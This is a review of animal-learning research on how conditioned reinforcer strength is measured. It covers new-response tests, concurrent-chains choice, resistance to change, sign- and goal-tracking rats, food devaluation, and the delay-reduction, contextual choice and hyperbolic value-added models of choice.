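# Do Different Tests of Conditioned Reinforcer Strength Agree?

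## What is a conditioned reinforcer, and how is its strength tested?

A conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus that reinforces behavior because it has been associated with something that already does so, usually food. A reinforcer is an event that makes a response more frequent when the event depends on the response. For example, a hungry rat presses a lever more often if pressing delivers a food pellet. Psychologists class food as a primary reinforcer because it has this effect without being associated with another reinforcer, whereas a light, tone or token needs that association. Thrailkill (2013), in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*, lists coins, poker chips and stickers among the objects that can become conditioned reinforcers. Hospitals, schools and drug clinics have long used such tokens to change people's behavior.

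The usual laboratory demonstration has two stages, described for rats in *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025). In the first, a neutral cue, such as a light, is repeatedly followed by food until the rat salivates when the light comes on. In the second, the rat can press a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food. Rats still press it repeatedly, which shows that the light has become a conditioned reinforcer.

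That shows that the light is a reinforcer, but not how strong a reinforcer it is. Food may follow one light every time and another only a few times, or one light may come on just before the food and another a minute before it. Ranking such stimuli requires a measure of strength, and psychologists have used four.

### The schedules behind the tests

Most of the relevant experiments use pigeons that peck lighted disks, called keys, or rats that press levers. The animals get food only now and then, according to a rule called a schedule of reinforcement.

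A variable-interval (VI) schedule makes a reinforcer available for the next response after intervals that vary around a mean. In the rat experiments of *Behavioral and genetic evidence for a novel animal model of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, for example, the mean was 180 seconds, intervals ranged from 6 to 719 seconds, and no signal marked when a reinforcer became available. Because the animal cannot tell when the next response will be reinforced, it does best to keep responding at a moderate pace. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, point out that if responding slows somewhat, the animal still collects roughly as many reinforcers as the experimenter arranged. The experimenter can therefore observe a drop in response rate without a similar drop in the rate of food.

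A multiple schedule alternates two or more components, each with its own schedule and signal. For example, a key might be red for some minutes while pecks produce food once a minute on average, then green while they produce food once every three minutes. The arrangement also works with people. Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, had students click a button on a computer screen for small sums of money. The button's color changed with the component, and the screen went black for ten seconds between components.

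A multiple schedule has the advantage of exposing one subject to both conditions in the same session, which can change the results. Nevin and Grace describe a 1961 experiment by Keesey and Kling in which the amount of food had almost no effect on response rate on ordinary VI schedules. But when three stimuli signaled three different amounts within the same session, response rate rose with the amount.

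A chain schedule runs schedules one after another. Pecks at a white key (the initial link) eventually turn the key red, and pecks at the red key (the terminal link) eventually produce food. No food comes while the key is white. The appearance of the red light may reinforce the pecks at white that produced it, and while the light stays on, it signals that pecking can now produce food. Much of the later trouble starts with these two functions. Concurrent chains offer two such chains side by side, so the animal can work toward either terminal link.

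Another test uses the observing response. On one key, periods of VI food alternate with periods of extinction, in which pecks produce nothing, and the key looks the same throughout. Pecking a second key briefly turns on a stimulus that shows which period is in force, but does not change how much food the pigeon gets. Pigeons still peck it. The common explanation, which *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* calls the conditioned reinforcement hypothesis, is that the signal for the food period has become reinforcing through its pairing with food.

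### Four tests

The *new-response test* is the second stage of the demonstration with the light. After the pairings, the animal can make a response it has never learned, which produces only the stimulus. The glossary of *The amygdala* adds a second lever that does nothing as a control, so that the experimenter can subtract presses due to restlessness or curiosity. In a variant, each of two levers produces a different stimulus, as in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, where each press turned on one of two cues for two seconds. The experimenter counts presses, and the stimulus the animal presses more for is the stronger one. Because the test gives no food, every press weakens the association it depends on, so the test cannot run for long.

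The second test measures *how much responding the stimulus maintains* over weeks of training. The animal might peck in the initial link of a chain or make observing responses. Once its behavior is stable, the experimenter measures responses per minute, and the stimulus that maintains the higher rate counts as stronger. The stimulus is still paired with food throughout, which maintains the association, but the food may also contribute directly to the responding.

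*Choice* tests usually use concurrent chains. Two keys are white. Pecks on the left one occasionally turn on red, pecks on the right one occasionally turn on green, and each color signals its own schedule of food. The experimenter counts pecks while the keys are white, a period called the initial links. If a pigeon makes 60 pecks on the left for every 30 on the right, its preference for red is 60/(60 + 30), or about 0.67, and red counts as the stronger conditioned reinforcer. The initial links are equal variable-interval (VI) schedules because pigeons on them seldom peck only one key, which lets the experimenter measure degrees of preference.

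In a test of *resistance to change*, the experimenter trains the animal until its behavior is steady in both components of a multiple schedule, and then disrupts both components equally. The experimenter can feed the animal before the session, give free food between components, or stop the food altogether. Costa and colleagues instead increased the force each response required, by switching their students from a mouse that needed about 1 newton per click to a spring-loaded button that needed 70. Resistance is measured as the response rate during disruption as a proportion of the baseline rate. Suppose pecking falls from 80 to 40 pecks a minute in one component and from 40 to 30 in the other. The first component keeps half its baseline rate and the second keeps three quarters, so responding in the second is more resistant, even though responding there is still slower. Researchers often take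 the logarithm of the proportion, which makes a fall from 100% to 50% equal in size to a fall from 50% to 25%.

### Producing a stimulus and responding in its presence

An animal can respond *to turn a stimulus on* or *while the stimulus is on*. The two kinds of responding are easy to confuse because they occur in the same training and often on the same key, but they can differ widely. Nevin and Grace cite a 1969 experiment by Neuringer in which pigeons worked equally hard to enter two terminal links with the same delay to food, even though they hardly pecked in the one that delivered food without requiring a peck. Someone who measured only pecking during the terminal links would have ranked the two far apart.

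The new-response test records responding that produces the stimulus, and nothing else. Choice in concurrent chains does too, since the pecks that count all fall in the initial links, before either colored light has come on. (Some experiments measure choice by a probe instead: they light two familiar keys together and count pecks at each. Both stimuli are then already present, which makes the probe a different measurement under the same name.)

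Response rate can measure responses that produce the stimulus, such as initial-link pecks and observing responses, or responses that occur in its presence and earn food, such as terminal-link pecks. The review *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* counts both the maintenance of choice and higher responding in terminal links as evidence about conditioned reinforcers. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the two rates as one measurement.

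Resistance to change is the hardest of these tests to classify. In its original form, the test measures how well responding holds up in the presence of a stimulus, such as a pigeon's pecking for food while a key is red. To test a conditioned reinforcer this way, an experimenter has to add a second stimulus. Thrailkill describes how Shahan and Podlesnik placed an observing-response procedure inside each component of a multiple schedule. The pigeon's observing responses produce signals for food and extinction, and they occur in the presence of another stimulus that marks the component. If observing resists disruption better in one component, the cause might be the signals it produces or the food that the component as a whole provides. To see the effect of the signals, the experimenter has to keep the food equal in both components, as Shahan and Podlesnik did when they varied how often the signals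 appeared.

### How the measure of strength shifted

The idea that behavior varies in strength is older than any of these procedures. Nevin and Grace trace it to Sherrington's 1906 work on reflexes, where strength meant how quickly and forcefully a reflex followed its stimulus. Pavlov also measured strength by how long a conditioned reflex lasted once food no longer followed the stimulus. In 1943 Clark Hull built a theory of learning around "habit strength", a hidden quantity that was supposed to be reflected in the speed, size, probability and persistence of a response. These measures did not always change together, which cast doubt on habit strength.

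B. F. Skinner, who founded the experimental study of responses that act on the environment, began with persistence as well. As Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, tell the story, Skinner first tried to equate strength with the number of responses an animal makes in extinction, found the measure unreliable, and went on writing about strength without a clear referent for it. In practice response rate filled the gap. (Thrailkill finds the definition by response rate already in Skinner's book of 1938, so the change was probably less orderly than a list of dates makes it look.)

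However, response rate alone does not separate how much food strengthens a behavior from how the schedule shapes it. A ratio schedule, which delivers food after a certain number of responses, produces faster responding than an interval schedule that delivers food just as often, because responding faster on a ratio schedule brings food sooner. The ratio schedule has shaped a faster way of responding, so it would be odd to conclude that the food has strengthened the behavior more.

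Richard Herrnstein turned to choice. In 1961 Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys with independent VI schedules and found that the share of pecks on each key roughly matched the share of food from it:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = r₁/(r₁ + r₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the response rates on the two keys and r₁ and r₂ the rates of food. In 1970 Herrnstein extended the rule to a single response by supposing that an animal always has something else to do. Let r₀ stand for the reinforcers it gets from everything else (grooming, looking around), in units of the food, and let k be the total of all its behavior. The rate of the measured response is then

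B = kr/(r + r₀)

If r₀ is 20 reinforcers an hour, a schedule that delivers 60 an hour should take up three quarters of the animal's behavior, and one that delivers 20 should take up half. On this view, even the rate of a single response reflects a choice. It depends on how much reinforcement the response produces relative to the alternatives, so it can fall when the alternatives improve, even if the response still produces the same amount.

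In 1974, John Nevin proposed equating strength with resistance to change. He trained pigeons on a multiple schedule with 60 reinforcers an hour in one component and 20 in the other, then gave free food between the components. Pecking fell by a smaller proportion in the richer component. Nevin and Grace defend the measure by comparing behavior to a concrete wall. Steel rods make the wall stronger, but the difference shows only under a load. Reinforcement might likewise make behavior more durable without making it faster. Researchers also value the measure because they think it reveals how a history of reinforcement carries forward in time, as Craig, Ringdahl and Sullivan mention in *Resistance to Change from Bench to Bedside (and Back Again)*.

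None of these measures has replaced the others. Costa and colleagues still name both response rate and resistance to change as indices of how effective a reinforcer is.

### One quantity or several?

Suppose that rats press more for a red light than for a green one in the new-response test. If the strength of a conditioned reinforcer is a single quantity, and each test gives a higher reading when strength is greater, then the red light should also maintain more responding, be chosen more often, and make behavior harder to disrupt. The sizes of the differences may vary, since one test may be far more sensitive than another, but every test should rank the two lights in the same order. Experiments have to show whether they do, and the answer matters because most studies use one test and then speak of strength in general.

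Researchers disagree about whether strength is a useful concept. Nevin and Grace abandon response rate as a measure of strength but hold that preference and resistance to change are independent measures of a single property, which they compare to the mass of a physical body. Simon and colleagues think the concept is superfluous because it is unclear what strength applies to or how to measure it. They ask which is stronger, whispering to a neighbor through an entire lecture or yelling out one answer in four years of study. The answer depends on whether strength is measured by loudness or by time spent. Agreement among the four tests would somewhat weaken Simon and colleagues' objection. Disagreement would support it, though it might also mean that one of the tests is a poor one.

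Strength also matters because a learned reinforcer may become a drive. A drive is a learned tendency to bring about a kind of outcome, and the tendency must outlast the original reward (*persistence*) and appear in settings outside training (*generalization*). The rat shows persistence if it keeps working for the light after food has stopped following it, or after the rat no longer wants the food. It shows generalization if it works for the light in a different chamber or by a means it never used in training.

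Rigoli makes a related distinction between means and ends. A rat that presses for the light only because it expects food is using the light as a means, and should stop when the food loses its value. Rigoli cites an experiment in which rats kept pressing for such a cue after researchers had paired the food with sickness. This result is evidence about whether the cue's effect persists, but it doesn't settle whether the effect generalizes to new situations, and a new lever in a familiar chamber differs only slightly from training.

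A stimulus can be a strong conditioned reinforcer without being a drive. Suppose an animal always chooses a light over the alternatives while food follows it, but loses interest in the light within an hour once the food stops. The light would rank first in a test of preference but fail the criterion of persistence. The same two criteria can apply to an artificial agent trained by reward, which may pursue an outcome only while the reward depends on it, or may keep pursuing it after that dependence ends and in other settings.

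## What does it show when an animal learns a new response for a conditioned reinforcer?

If an animal learns a new response that produces only the stimulus, that is good evidence that the stimulus is a reinforcer. But animals press levers for many reasons, and experimenters do not all count the same thing in this test.

### Why the response has to be new

Some early experiments tested a response the animal had already learned. *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement* (González, Seitz and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1938 experiment in which Bugelski trained rats to press a lever for a food pellet that came with a click. Bugelski then stopped the food, and rats that still got the click when they pressed did so more than rats that got nothing. The click may have reinforced pressing, or the rats that heard it may have been slower to react to the loss of food because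 a session with clicks resembles training more than a silent one does.

A new response avoids this problem, provided it really is new. *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018), a review of research on training animals with clickers, describes an experiment with 48 horses in which two tests of the same buzzer gave different results. All the horses learned to press a lever for grain, and half of them were then trained with a buzzer accompanying the grain. When the grain stopped, the buzzer did not keep those horses pressing any longer than the others. The experimenters next used the buzzer to train the horses to press a flap, and the horses that had heard it with grain pressed the flap more.

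Dorey and Cox doubt that the flap result shows conditioned reinforcement. A horse pushes both the lever and the flap with its nose, so the old behavior may have carried over. They would have preferred a quite different response, such as pulling a rope. Their objection is not decisive, because the control horses had pushed the lever too. Still, pushing something and hearing a buzzer was more like the buzzer-trained horses' earlier experience than the control horses', which is the same difficulty as with Bugelski's click.

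### What the controls rule out

King, Tripi and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, ran the test on 1,528 rats at the University at Buffalo. The rats came from a genetically diverse stock bred from eight inbred strains. On each of five days, a lighted lever entered the chamber 25 times for 8 seconds each, and a banana-flavored pellet followed each time. Pressing the lever had no effect on the food.

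The day after the last pairings, the experimenters removed the food cup and put the lever in its place, with a hole on either side. When a rat poked its nose into the active hole, the lever extended into the chamber for 3 seconds. Poking the inactive hole did nothing. The rats received no food during the 40-minute session.

The inactive hole controls for general arousal, which should raise pokes in both holes. It does not control for sensory reward, because only the active hole produces the light or lever movement, and a rat may poke just to produce these even if they have never been paired with food.

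To rule that out, experimenters need a comparison group that is equally familiar with the stimulus but has not had it paired with a reward. *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience* (Villaruel and Chaudhri, 2016) pooled five experiments with rats. In the paired group, a small drink of 15% alcohol followed each 10-second appearance of a lever. In the unpaired group, the alcohol came midway between one appearance and the next. Both groups saw the lever equally often and received the same number of drinks. If only the paired rats prefer the active hole, the lever's novelty, its appeal as a moving object and the general effects of alcohol cannot explain the preference, because they were the same for both groups.

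The unpaired group is an imperfect control. Alcohol never came within about a minute of the lever, so these rats could have learned that the lever meant a wait for alcohol. A lever that signals a wait might be less attractive than one that signals nothing, which would make the paired group look better than it should. For their control, González and colleagues instead trained rats with a light and one sound together, then let them press for another sound that had never come with food.

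The test also needs to control for the novelty of the lever. In the cocaine experiments of *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, the inactive lever had been in the chamber throughout training, but the active lever first appeared at the test, so a rat might have pressed it more because it was new. The researchers therefore designed a further experiment, with a light and tone that signaled water, in which both levers were new to the rats at the test.

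King and colleagues report no unpaired group, and a rat might poke a little for any lever that lights up and moves. Their comparisons between kinds of rat are therefore better supported than their conclusion that the lever was a reinforcer for every kind.

### Rats that approach the cue and rats that approach the food

When the lever comes in, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to it and press or gnaw it, although this gains them nothing. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the cup where the food will arrive. Both kinds have learned that the lever predicts food.

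King and colleagues placed each rat on a scale from −1 (always the food cup) to +1 (always the lever) by averaging three numbers:

- the probability of pressing the lever on a trial minus the probability of entering the cup
- lever presses minus cup entries, divided by their sum
- the delay before entering the cup minus the delay before pressing the lever, divided by 8 seconds

Suppose a rat presses the lever on 90% of trials and enters the cup on 20%, makes 60 presses and 20 entries, and takes an average of 3 seconds to reach the lever and 7 to reach the cup. Its scores are 0.7 for probability, 0.5 for number of responses and 0.5 for latency, which average to an index of 0.57. King and colleagues classified rats above 0.5 as sign-trackers, rats below −0.5 as goal-trackers, and the rest as intermediates.

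They then took three scores from the new-response test: pokes in the active and inactive holes, lever presentations earned, and lever presses per presentation. Rats of every kind poked more in the active hole, and sign-trackers scored higher than the other rats on all three measures. The cue-approach index accounted for 38% of the variance in lever presses per presentation among males and 48% among females (equivalent to correlations of about 0.62 and 0.69), but for much less of the variance in pokes and in earned presentations.

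King and colleagues regard presses per presentation as the most direct measure of the lever's motivational value in this test. However, rats are classed as sign-trackers because they press the lever when it comes in, and this score measures the same behavior. Much of the 38% and 48% may therefore be the same habit measured twice, a few days apart. The rats also make these presses while the lever is present, whereas the new response is the poke that produces the lever. Poking was much more weakly related to cue approach.

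Some scoring methods combine the pokes a rat makes to obtain the lever with its presses on the lever itself. At the University of Michigan, where researchers tested another 1,188 rats from the same stock, the score was active pokes minus inactive pokes, plus lever presses. A rat that made 60 active pokes, 20 inactive pokes and 10 lever presses would score 50. A rat that made 30 active pokes, 20 inactive pokes and 80 lever presses would score 90, even though it made half as many active pokes to obtain the lever.

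The form of the stimulus matters too. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014), in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, trained rats with a lever and a tone together and later let them poke for each separately. The rats poked more for the lever. Sign-trackers poked more for the lever than goal-trackers did, but the two groups did not differ in their pokes for the tone. A rat can approach and handle a lever, but not a tone. Since the lever and tone had come with the same food, the difference in pokes must depend on something about the stimuli themselves rather than on how often food followed each.

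Goal-trackers suggest that predicting food is not enough to make a stimulus a strong reinforcer. Rats that genetically lack the dopamine transporter suggest the same. *The Lack of Dopamine Transporter Is Associated With Conditional Associative Learning Impairments* reports that these rats learned the pairing normally but preferred the active hole less than ordinary rats did.

### Food cues and cocaine cues

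If a rat's score reflected a general sensitivity to conditioned reinforcers, a rat that responds strongly to a food cue should also respond strongly to a cue for another reward. King and colleagues tested this with cocaine. Each Buffalo rat received four injections of cocaine on a floor of one texture and four of saline on a floor of another, and then chose how to divide its time between the two floors.

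The rats came to spend more time on the cocaine floor, but the size of this increase was unrelated to the food-cue index. When the researchers looked for common factors behind all the measures, the index and lever presses per presentation shared a factor that did not include the cocaine measures. In Michigan, the cocaine cue was a whole chamber. Rats later moved around more in that chamber even without the drug, and this increase was also unrelated to how they had responded to the food cue.

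Scores for the food cue did not predict scores for the cocaine cue. The experiment changed several things at once, so this result does not show that food cues and cocaine cues reinforce behavior independently. The cocaine cue was a floor, which a rat cannot walk up to and press, and the rats did not learn a new response to obtain it. King and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a different strain, in which sign-trackers came to prefer a cocaine-paired floor and goal-trackers did not, so the relation may also vary with the strain.

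### The same test on four days

Villaruel and Chaudhri ran the new-response test four times, about a day apart, for half an hour each. Each of the first three pokes in the active hole inserted the lever for 2.5 seconds. After that, a rat needed one, two or three pokes for each presentation, which was meant to limit how often it encountered the lever without alcohol.

In the first test, the groups did not differ reliably in their preference for the active hole. Sign-trackers made more pokes in total than goal-trackers, but the inactive hole is included to distinguish more poking overall from a preference for the active hole. In the second and third tests, sign-trackers clearly preferred the active hole, while goal-trackers and unpaired rats did not. By the fourth test, the preference had disappeared. An experimenter who tested these rats only once, on the first or last day, would have reported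 that the lever was not a conditioned reinforcer.

Villaruel and Chaudhri suggest that the unfamiliar holes hid the effect at first and that extinction removed it at the end, since the lever had by then appeared many times without alcohol. Srey, Maddux and Chaudhri (2015), in *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues*, also found that the effect started late and that pokes fell from test to test. However, theirs was one of the five experiments that Villaruel and Chaudhri pooled, so it is not independent support. The change over days is also less certain than the separate tests suggest. When Villaruel and Chaudhri analyzed all four tests together, they found no reliable evidence that the groups' preferences changed from one test to another (p = 0.136). The difference in the first test was small and uncertain, but the effect may still have been present.

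In all four tests, the sign-trackers kept pressing the lever whenever it appeared. So on the fourth day, the lever seemed to have lost its effect on behavior by one measure but not by another, though both measures came from the same rats in the same half hour. Villaruel and Chaudhri take this as a sign that approaching a cue and being reinforced by it are separate processes.

Thirteen of the 76 paired rats began as goal-trackers and became sign-trackers over 24 training sessions. Nine of them took the test, and the lever worked as a reinforcer about as well for them as for rats that had approached it from the start. Nobody tested such rats before the switch, so the experiment does not show whether the lever became reinforcing only when they began to approach it.

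### Does the stimulus still work when the food is no longer wanted?

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) found evidence that rats work for a cue even after sickness has put them off the food. As Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first saw a visual cue followed by sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and turns them against whatever they have just consumed. Afterwards, the rats still learned to press a lever that turned on the cue.

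The rats learned to press the lever after the sickness, so they were not just continuing an old habit. The food could not have been the attraction by then, so the cue must still have been able to reinforce a response. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, obtained the same result with more controls. Their rats learned that one cue came with flavored pellets. Then, over two or three sessions, half of the rats ate the pellets in their home cages and became sick immediately afterward, until they refused the pellets. The other half had the pellets and the sickness on alternate days, so they did not connect the two. At the test, one response turned on the food cue for one second and another turned on a control cue.

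The rats responded more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and devaluing the pellets by pairing them with sickness had no detectable effect. With only 11 rats, the experiment could not exclude a moderate drop in responding. A second group of 12 rats, the controls for a brain-lesion experiment, again showed no effect of devaluation.

Burke and colleagues also created a cue that predicted one particular food and little else. Suppose one light signals banana pellets and another signals grape pellets, which the rats like equally well. The experimenter now adds a different sound to each light and gives banana pellets after both combinations. The sound added to the banana light is redundant, because the light already predicts everything about the pellet. When the grape light comes on, the rat already expects an equally good pellet, so it learns from the added sound only that the flavor will be banana.

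When five rats could work for these cues, they responded more for the flavor-specific sound than for the redundant one, and about as much as for a light with ordinary training. But in a related experiment that Burke and colleagues describe, devaluing the food eliminated responding for the flavor-specific sound. Devaluation can evidently affect what a rat does at the test, which counters a possible objection to the devaluation results, namely that rats that got sick in their home cages might still want the food in the test chamber.

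Cues with equal scores in the new-response test can therefore differ in persistence. An ordinary food cue and a flavor-specific one may support the same amount of responding while the animal likes the food, but only the ordinary cue keeps its effect once the animal no longer likes the food. An experimenter has to devalue the food to detect this difference.

Even for the ordinary cue, this persistence is limited. Parkinson and colleagues changed the value of the food, but they did not give the rats long experience of the cue without food. The alcohol experiments gave rats more experience of the cue without the reward, and by the fourth half-hour test the rats no longer worked for the lever. A cue that still reinforces responding after the animal stops wanting the reward may therefore lose that effect once it stops predicting the reward.

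### How far the effect generalizes

When a stimulus reinforces an action that never produced food, its effect has transferred from one kind of behavior to another, which is more than a rat shows by continuing an old habit. But the test usually comes within a few days of training, and the rat works for the same stimulus it was trained with.

González and colleagues paired a light and a sound, presented together, with a sugar pellet 32 times a day for four days. The rats then got a lever for the first time. Pressing it produced the light and sound together for one group and the sound alone for another. For the control group, it produced a sound that had never been paired with food.

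After 128 pairings, rats that got the full combination of light and sound pressed far more than the others, while rats that got only the familiar sound pressed no more than the controls did for a sound with no history of food. González and colleagues give two possible reasons. The rats may have learned about the combination as a single thing that the sound alone did not resemble closely enough, or they may have learned mostly about the light and little about the sound. If the second is right, the result is weaker evidence about generalization, because the sound would never have become much of a reinforcer. A group that pressed for the light alone would have helped to separate these explanations.

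The effect also does not pass readily from one stimulus to another. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats pressed a new lever for a cue that had been paired with food, but not for a cue whose only link to food was that it had been paired with the food cue. Rats could in principle infer food from this indirect cue, but evidently that was not enough to make them press for it. One weakness is that all the rats were tested with the indirect cue first and with the food cue in a later session. The alcohol experiments suggest that an effect can go undetected in a first session and show up in a second.

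### Why the score is a poor scale of strength

The number of responses in this test depends both on how effective the stimulus is at the start and on how quickly it loses its effect during the test. King and colleagues gave each rat 125 pairings of lever and food. If one rat then earns 40 presentations of the lever in the test and another earns 10, the first has seen the lever without food four times as often. A stimulus that is more effective at the start therefore loses its effect faster, which shrinks the differences the test is supposed to measure. Requiring several responses per presentation, as Villaruel and Chaudhri did, slows this loss but doesn't prevent it.

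It is also hard to tell how much of a decline in pressing comes from the sound losing its association with food. González and colleagues compared the first and last five minutes of testing and found that rats pressed less at the end. But pressing did not fall detectably more among rats that worked for the trained combination than among the controls, whose sound had not been paired with food. Some of the decline was probably due to boredom with the lever and its effects.

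The total also depends on how quickly a rat learns the response and how much time it spends at the cue, since it can't poke a hole while gnawing a lever. These factors can differ even between animals for which the stimulus is equally reinforcing. González and colleagues list as an open question whether a cue's power as a reinforcer is proportional to the strength of its association with food. Until someone settles that, 80 presses for one stimulus and 40 for another are a reason to rank the first higher under those conditions, but not to call it twice as strong.

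## What does choice between two conditioned reinforcers measure?

In a choice test, unlike in the new-response test, food keeps following both stimuli, so they do not lose their effect during measurement. The experimenter can therefore collect thousands of pecks from one pigeon. But the preference calculated from those pecks depends on how long the pigeon has to wait before either stimulus comes on, as well as on the stimuli themselves. Theorists disagree about whether the wait changes the value of the stimuli or only the sensitivity of the measure.

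### How concurrent chains work

A simple choice between two sources of food mixes preference with the effects of the schedules, much as response rate does. Romanowich (2007), in *The Effects of Temporal Context on Preference in a Multiple Schedule*, points out that a pigeon with a ratio schedule on one key and an interval schedule on the other does best to peck fast at the first and visit the second now and then, regardless of which it prefers. Autor devised concurrent chains in 1960 to separate preference from schedule effects. Researchers still use them. Gomes-Ng, Austin and colleagues did so in *Divided Control by Past Behavior, Present Stimuli, and Future Outcome Value* to study how an outcome's value affects the control that different stimuli have over pigeons' choices.

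Romanowich's procedure is typical. The initial links are two white bars, each with a separate VI 60-second timer. When the pigeon completes one of them, the other key goes dark. The terminal link is VI 15 seconds on one key and VI 45 seconds on the other. A peck cannot start a terminal link within two seconds of a peck at the other key, which keeps the procedure from rewarding switching itself.

Because the two initial links have the same schedule, a pigeon that pecks more at one of them must prefer either what that link leads to or that side of the chamber. Romanowich's four pigeons made an average of 69% of their initial-link pecks on the key that led to the shorter wait. That average is somewhat inflated, because Romanowich discarded and reran eight conditions in which a pigeon had preferred the longer wait. Something other than the terminal links, probably a preference for one side, can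 evidently outweigh a threefold difference in waiting time.

In early experiments, Autor and Herrnstein both found that the share of initial-link pecks matched the share of food in the terminal links. Terminal links of 15 and 45 seconds deliver food at rates of 4 and 1.33 a minute, so the 15-second link's share of pecks should be 4/5.33, or 0.75. If this had held in general, a pigeon's preference would have directly measured the relative value of two conditioned reinforcers.

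### Delay reduction

In 1969 Edmund Fantino gave pigeons a choice between a VI 30-second initial link that led to a VI 90-second terminal link, and a VI 90-second initial link that led to a VI 30-second terminal link. The two waits added up to 120 seconds on either key, so a pigeon that cared only about the total should have been indifferent. A pigeon that matched the food rates in the terminal links should have made 75% of its pecks on the key with the shorter terminal link. The pigeons made about 90% of their pecks on that key.

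Fantino proposed that a stimulus reinforces behavior to the extent that it signals a reduction in the wait for food. Let T be the average time to food from the start of the initial links, and let tL and tR be the average waits in the left and right terminal links. The share of choices for the left is then

(T − tL) / [(T − tL) + (T − tR)]

The formula applies when both waits are shorter than T. If one is longer, its stimulus signals that food is further off than average, and the pigeon should choose the other key every time.

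The 90% follows from this. The two timers together allow an entry every 22.5 seconds on average, and three entries in four lead to the 90-second link, so the average terminal wait is 75 seconds and T is 97.5. The 30-second stimulus reduces the wait by 67.5 seconds and the 90-second stimulus by only 7.5, and 67.5/75 is 0.90. (Squires and Fantino added a correction for unequal initial links in 1971, which makes no difference when they are equal.)

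Suppose that red signals food in 10 seconds and green signals food in 20, after equal VI 60-second initial links. With both timers running, the first entry to a terminal link comes after 30 seconds on average. The average terminal wait is 15 seconds, so T is 45. Red reduces the wait by 35 seconds and green by 25, so the predicted preference for red is 35/60, or 0.58. If the experimenter lengthens the initial links to VI 600 seconds, T becomes 315, the reductions become 305 and 295, and the predicted preference falls to 0.51. The lights still signal the same delays to food, but an experimenter who saw only the second result might conclude that they were equally strong.

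Pigeons behave this way. Fantino kept the terminal links at VI 30 and VI 90 seconds and lengthened the initial links from VI 40 to VI 600 seconds. Preference fell from exclusive choice of the shorter terminal link to near indifference, a result several laboratories have repeated. Because the terminal-link food rates stayed the same throughout, choice does not, as a general rule, match those rates.

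According to delay-reduction theory, the lights themselves change in value. A light that signals a 90-second wait should be a reinforcer when the average wait is six minutes, but not when it is 80 seconds. Auge found something like this in 1974 with observing responses. Two schedules alternated, one with food after one minute and the other after five, and pigeons could turn on a signal for whichever was in force. Food followed both signals, but only the signal for the shorter wait kept the pigeons observing.

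### Models in which the stimulus keeps its value

Randolph Grace explained the same shrinking preference without any change in the stimuli. Grace (1995), in *Temporal context and choice*, assumes that the value of a terminal-link stimulus is independent of its temporal context, and that the context determines how strongly a difference in value affects choice. Grace called this the contextual choice model. In a simple form, the ratio of left to right pecks is

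BL/BR = b × (iR/iL)^a₁ × (tR/tL)^(a₂ × Tt/Ti)

In this equation, b is any side bias, iL and iR are the average intervals of the initial-link schedules, and a₁ and a₂ measure how sensitive the animal is to the initial and terminal links. Tt and Ti are the average times the animal spends in the terminal and initial links for each food delivery. With equal initial links, no bias and a₂ at 1, the ratio in the worked example reduces to 2 raised to the power Tt/Ti. After VI 60-second initial links, the exponent is 15/30, which gives a ratio of 1.41 and a preference of 0.59. After VI 600-second links, the exponent is 15/300, and preference falls to 0.51. These preferences are almost the same as Fantino's, but here red is worth twice as much as green in both cases.

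James Mazur's hyperbolic value-added model, which Mazur (2001), in *Hyperbolic value addition and general models of animal choice*, derived from a simpler model of how animals choose between delays, starts from the value of a delayed reward:

V = A / (1 + KD)

D is the delay, A is the value of the reward with no delay, and K sets how fast value falls. A terminal link has a value VL or VR that depends on the wait from its own start. The initial links have a value Vi that depends on the whole wait from their start. Choice depends on how much value the animal gains when a terminal link begins:

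BL/BR = b × (rL/rR)^aᵢ × (VL − aₜVi) / (VR − aₜVi)

rL and rR are the rates at which the two initial links give access to their terminal links, and aᵢ and aₜ again measure sensitivity. In this model, as in Grace's, the value of a light depends only on its own delay. Only the starting point from which the pigeon's gain is measured changes.

The table gives the preference for red over green under each model, with delays of 10 and 20 seconds. The values were calculated assuming no side bias, with a₂, aₜ and A set to 1, K set to 0.2, and every delay treated as fixed at its average.

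| Initial links | Average time to food (T) | Delay reduction | Contextual choice | Hyperbolic value-added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI 20 s | 25 s | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| VI 60 s | 45 s | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| VI 600 s | 315 s | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

All three models rank red above green and predict a weaker preference after longer initial links. They differ most clearly in the bottom row. As the initial links grow, the preference predicted by delay reduction and contextual choice approaches 0.50. In Mazur's model, Vi approaches zero, so subtracting it has little effect, and preference approaches the level set by the ratio of VL to VR, which is about 0.63 with these settings.

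### Tests between the models

Overall fit to the data has not settled which model is right. As Romanowich recounts, Grace fitted the contextual choice model to 19 published experiments and accounted for over 90% of the variance, against 54% for delay reduction. But Grace's model had more free parameters (numbers the researcher can adjust to fit the data). When Mazur gave the other models extra parameters, contextual choice accounted for 91%, hyperbolic value-added for 89% and delay reduction for 83%. Most experiments used conditions in which the models make similar predictions, so an experiment must be designed to tell them apart.

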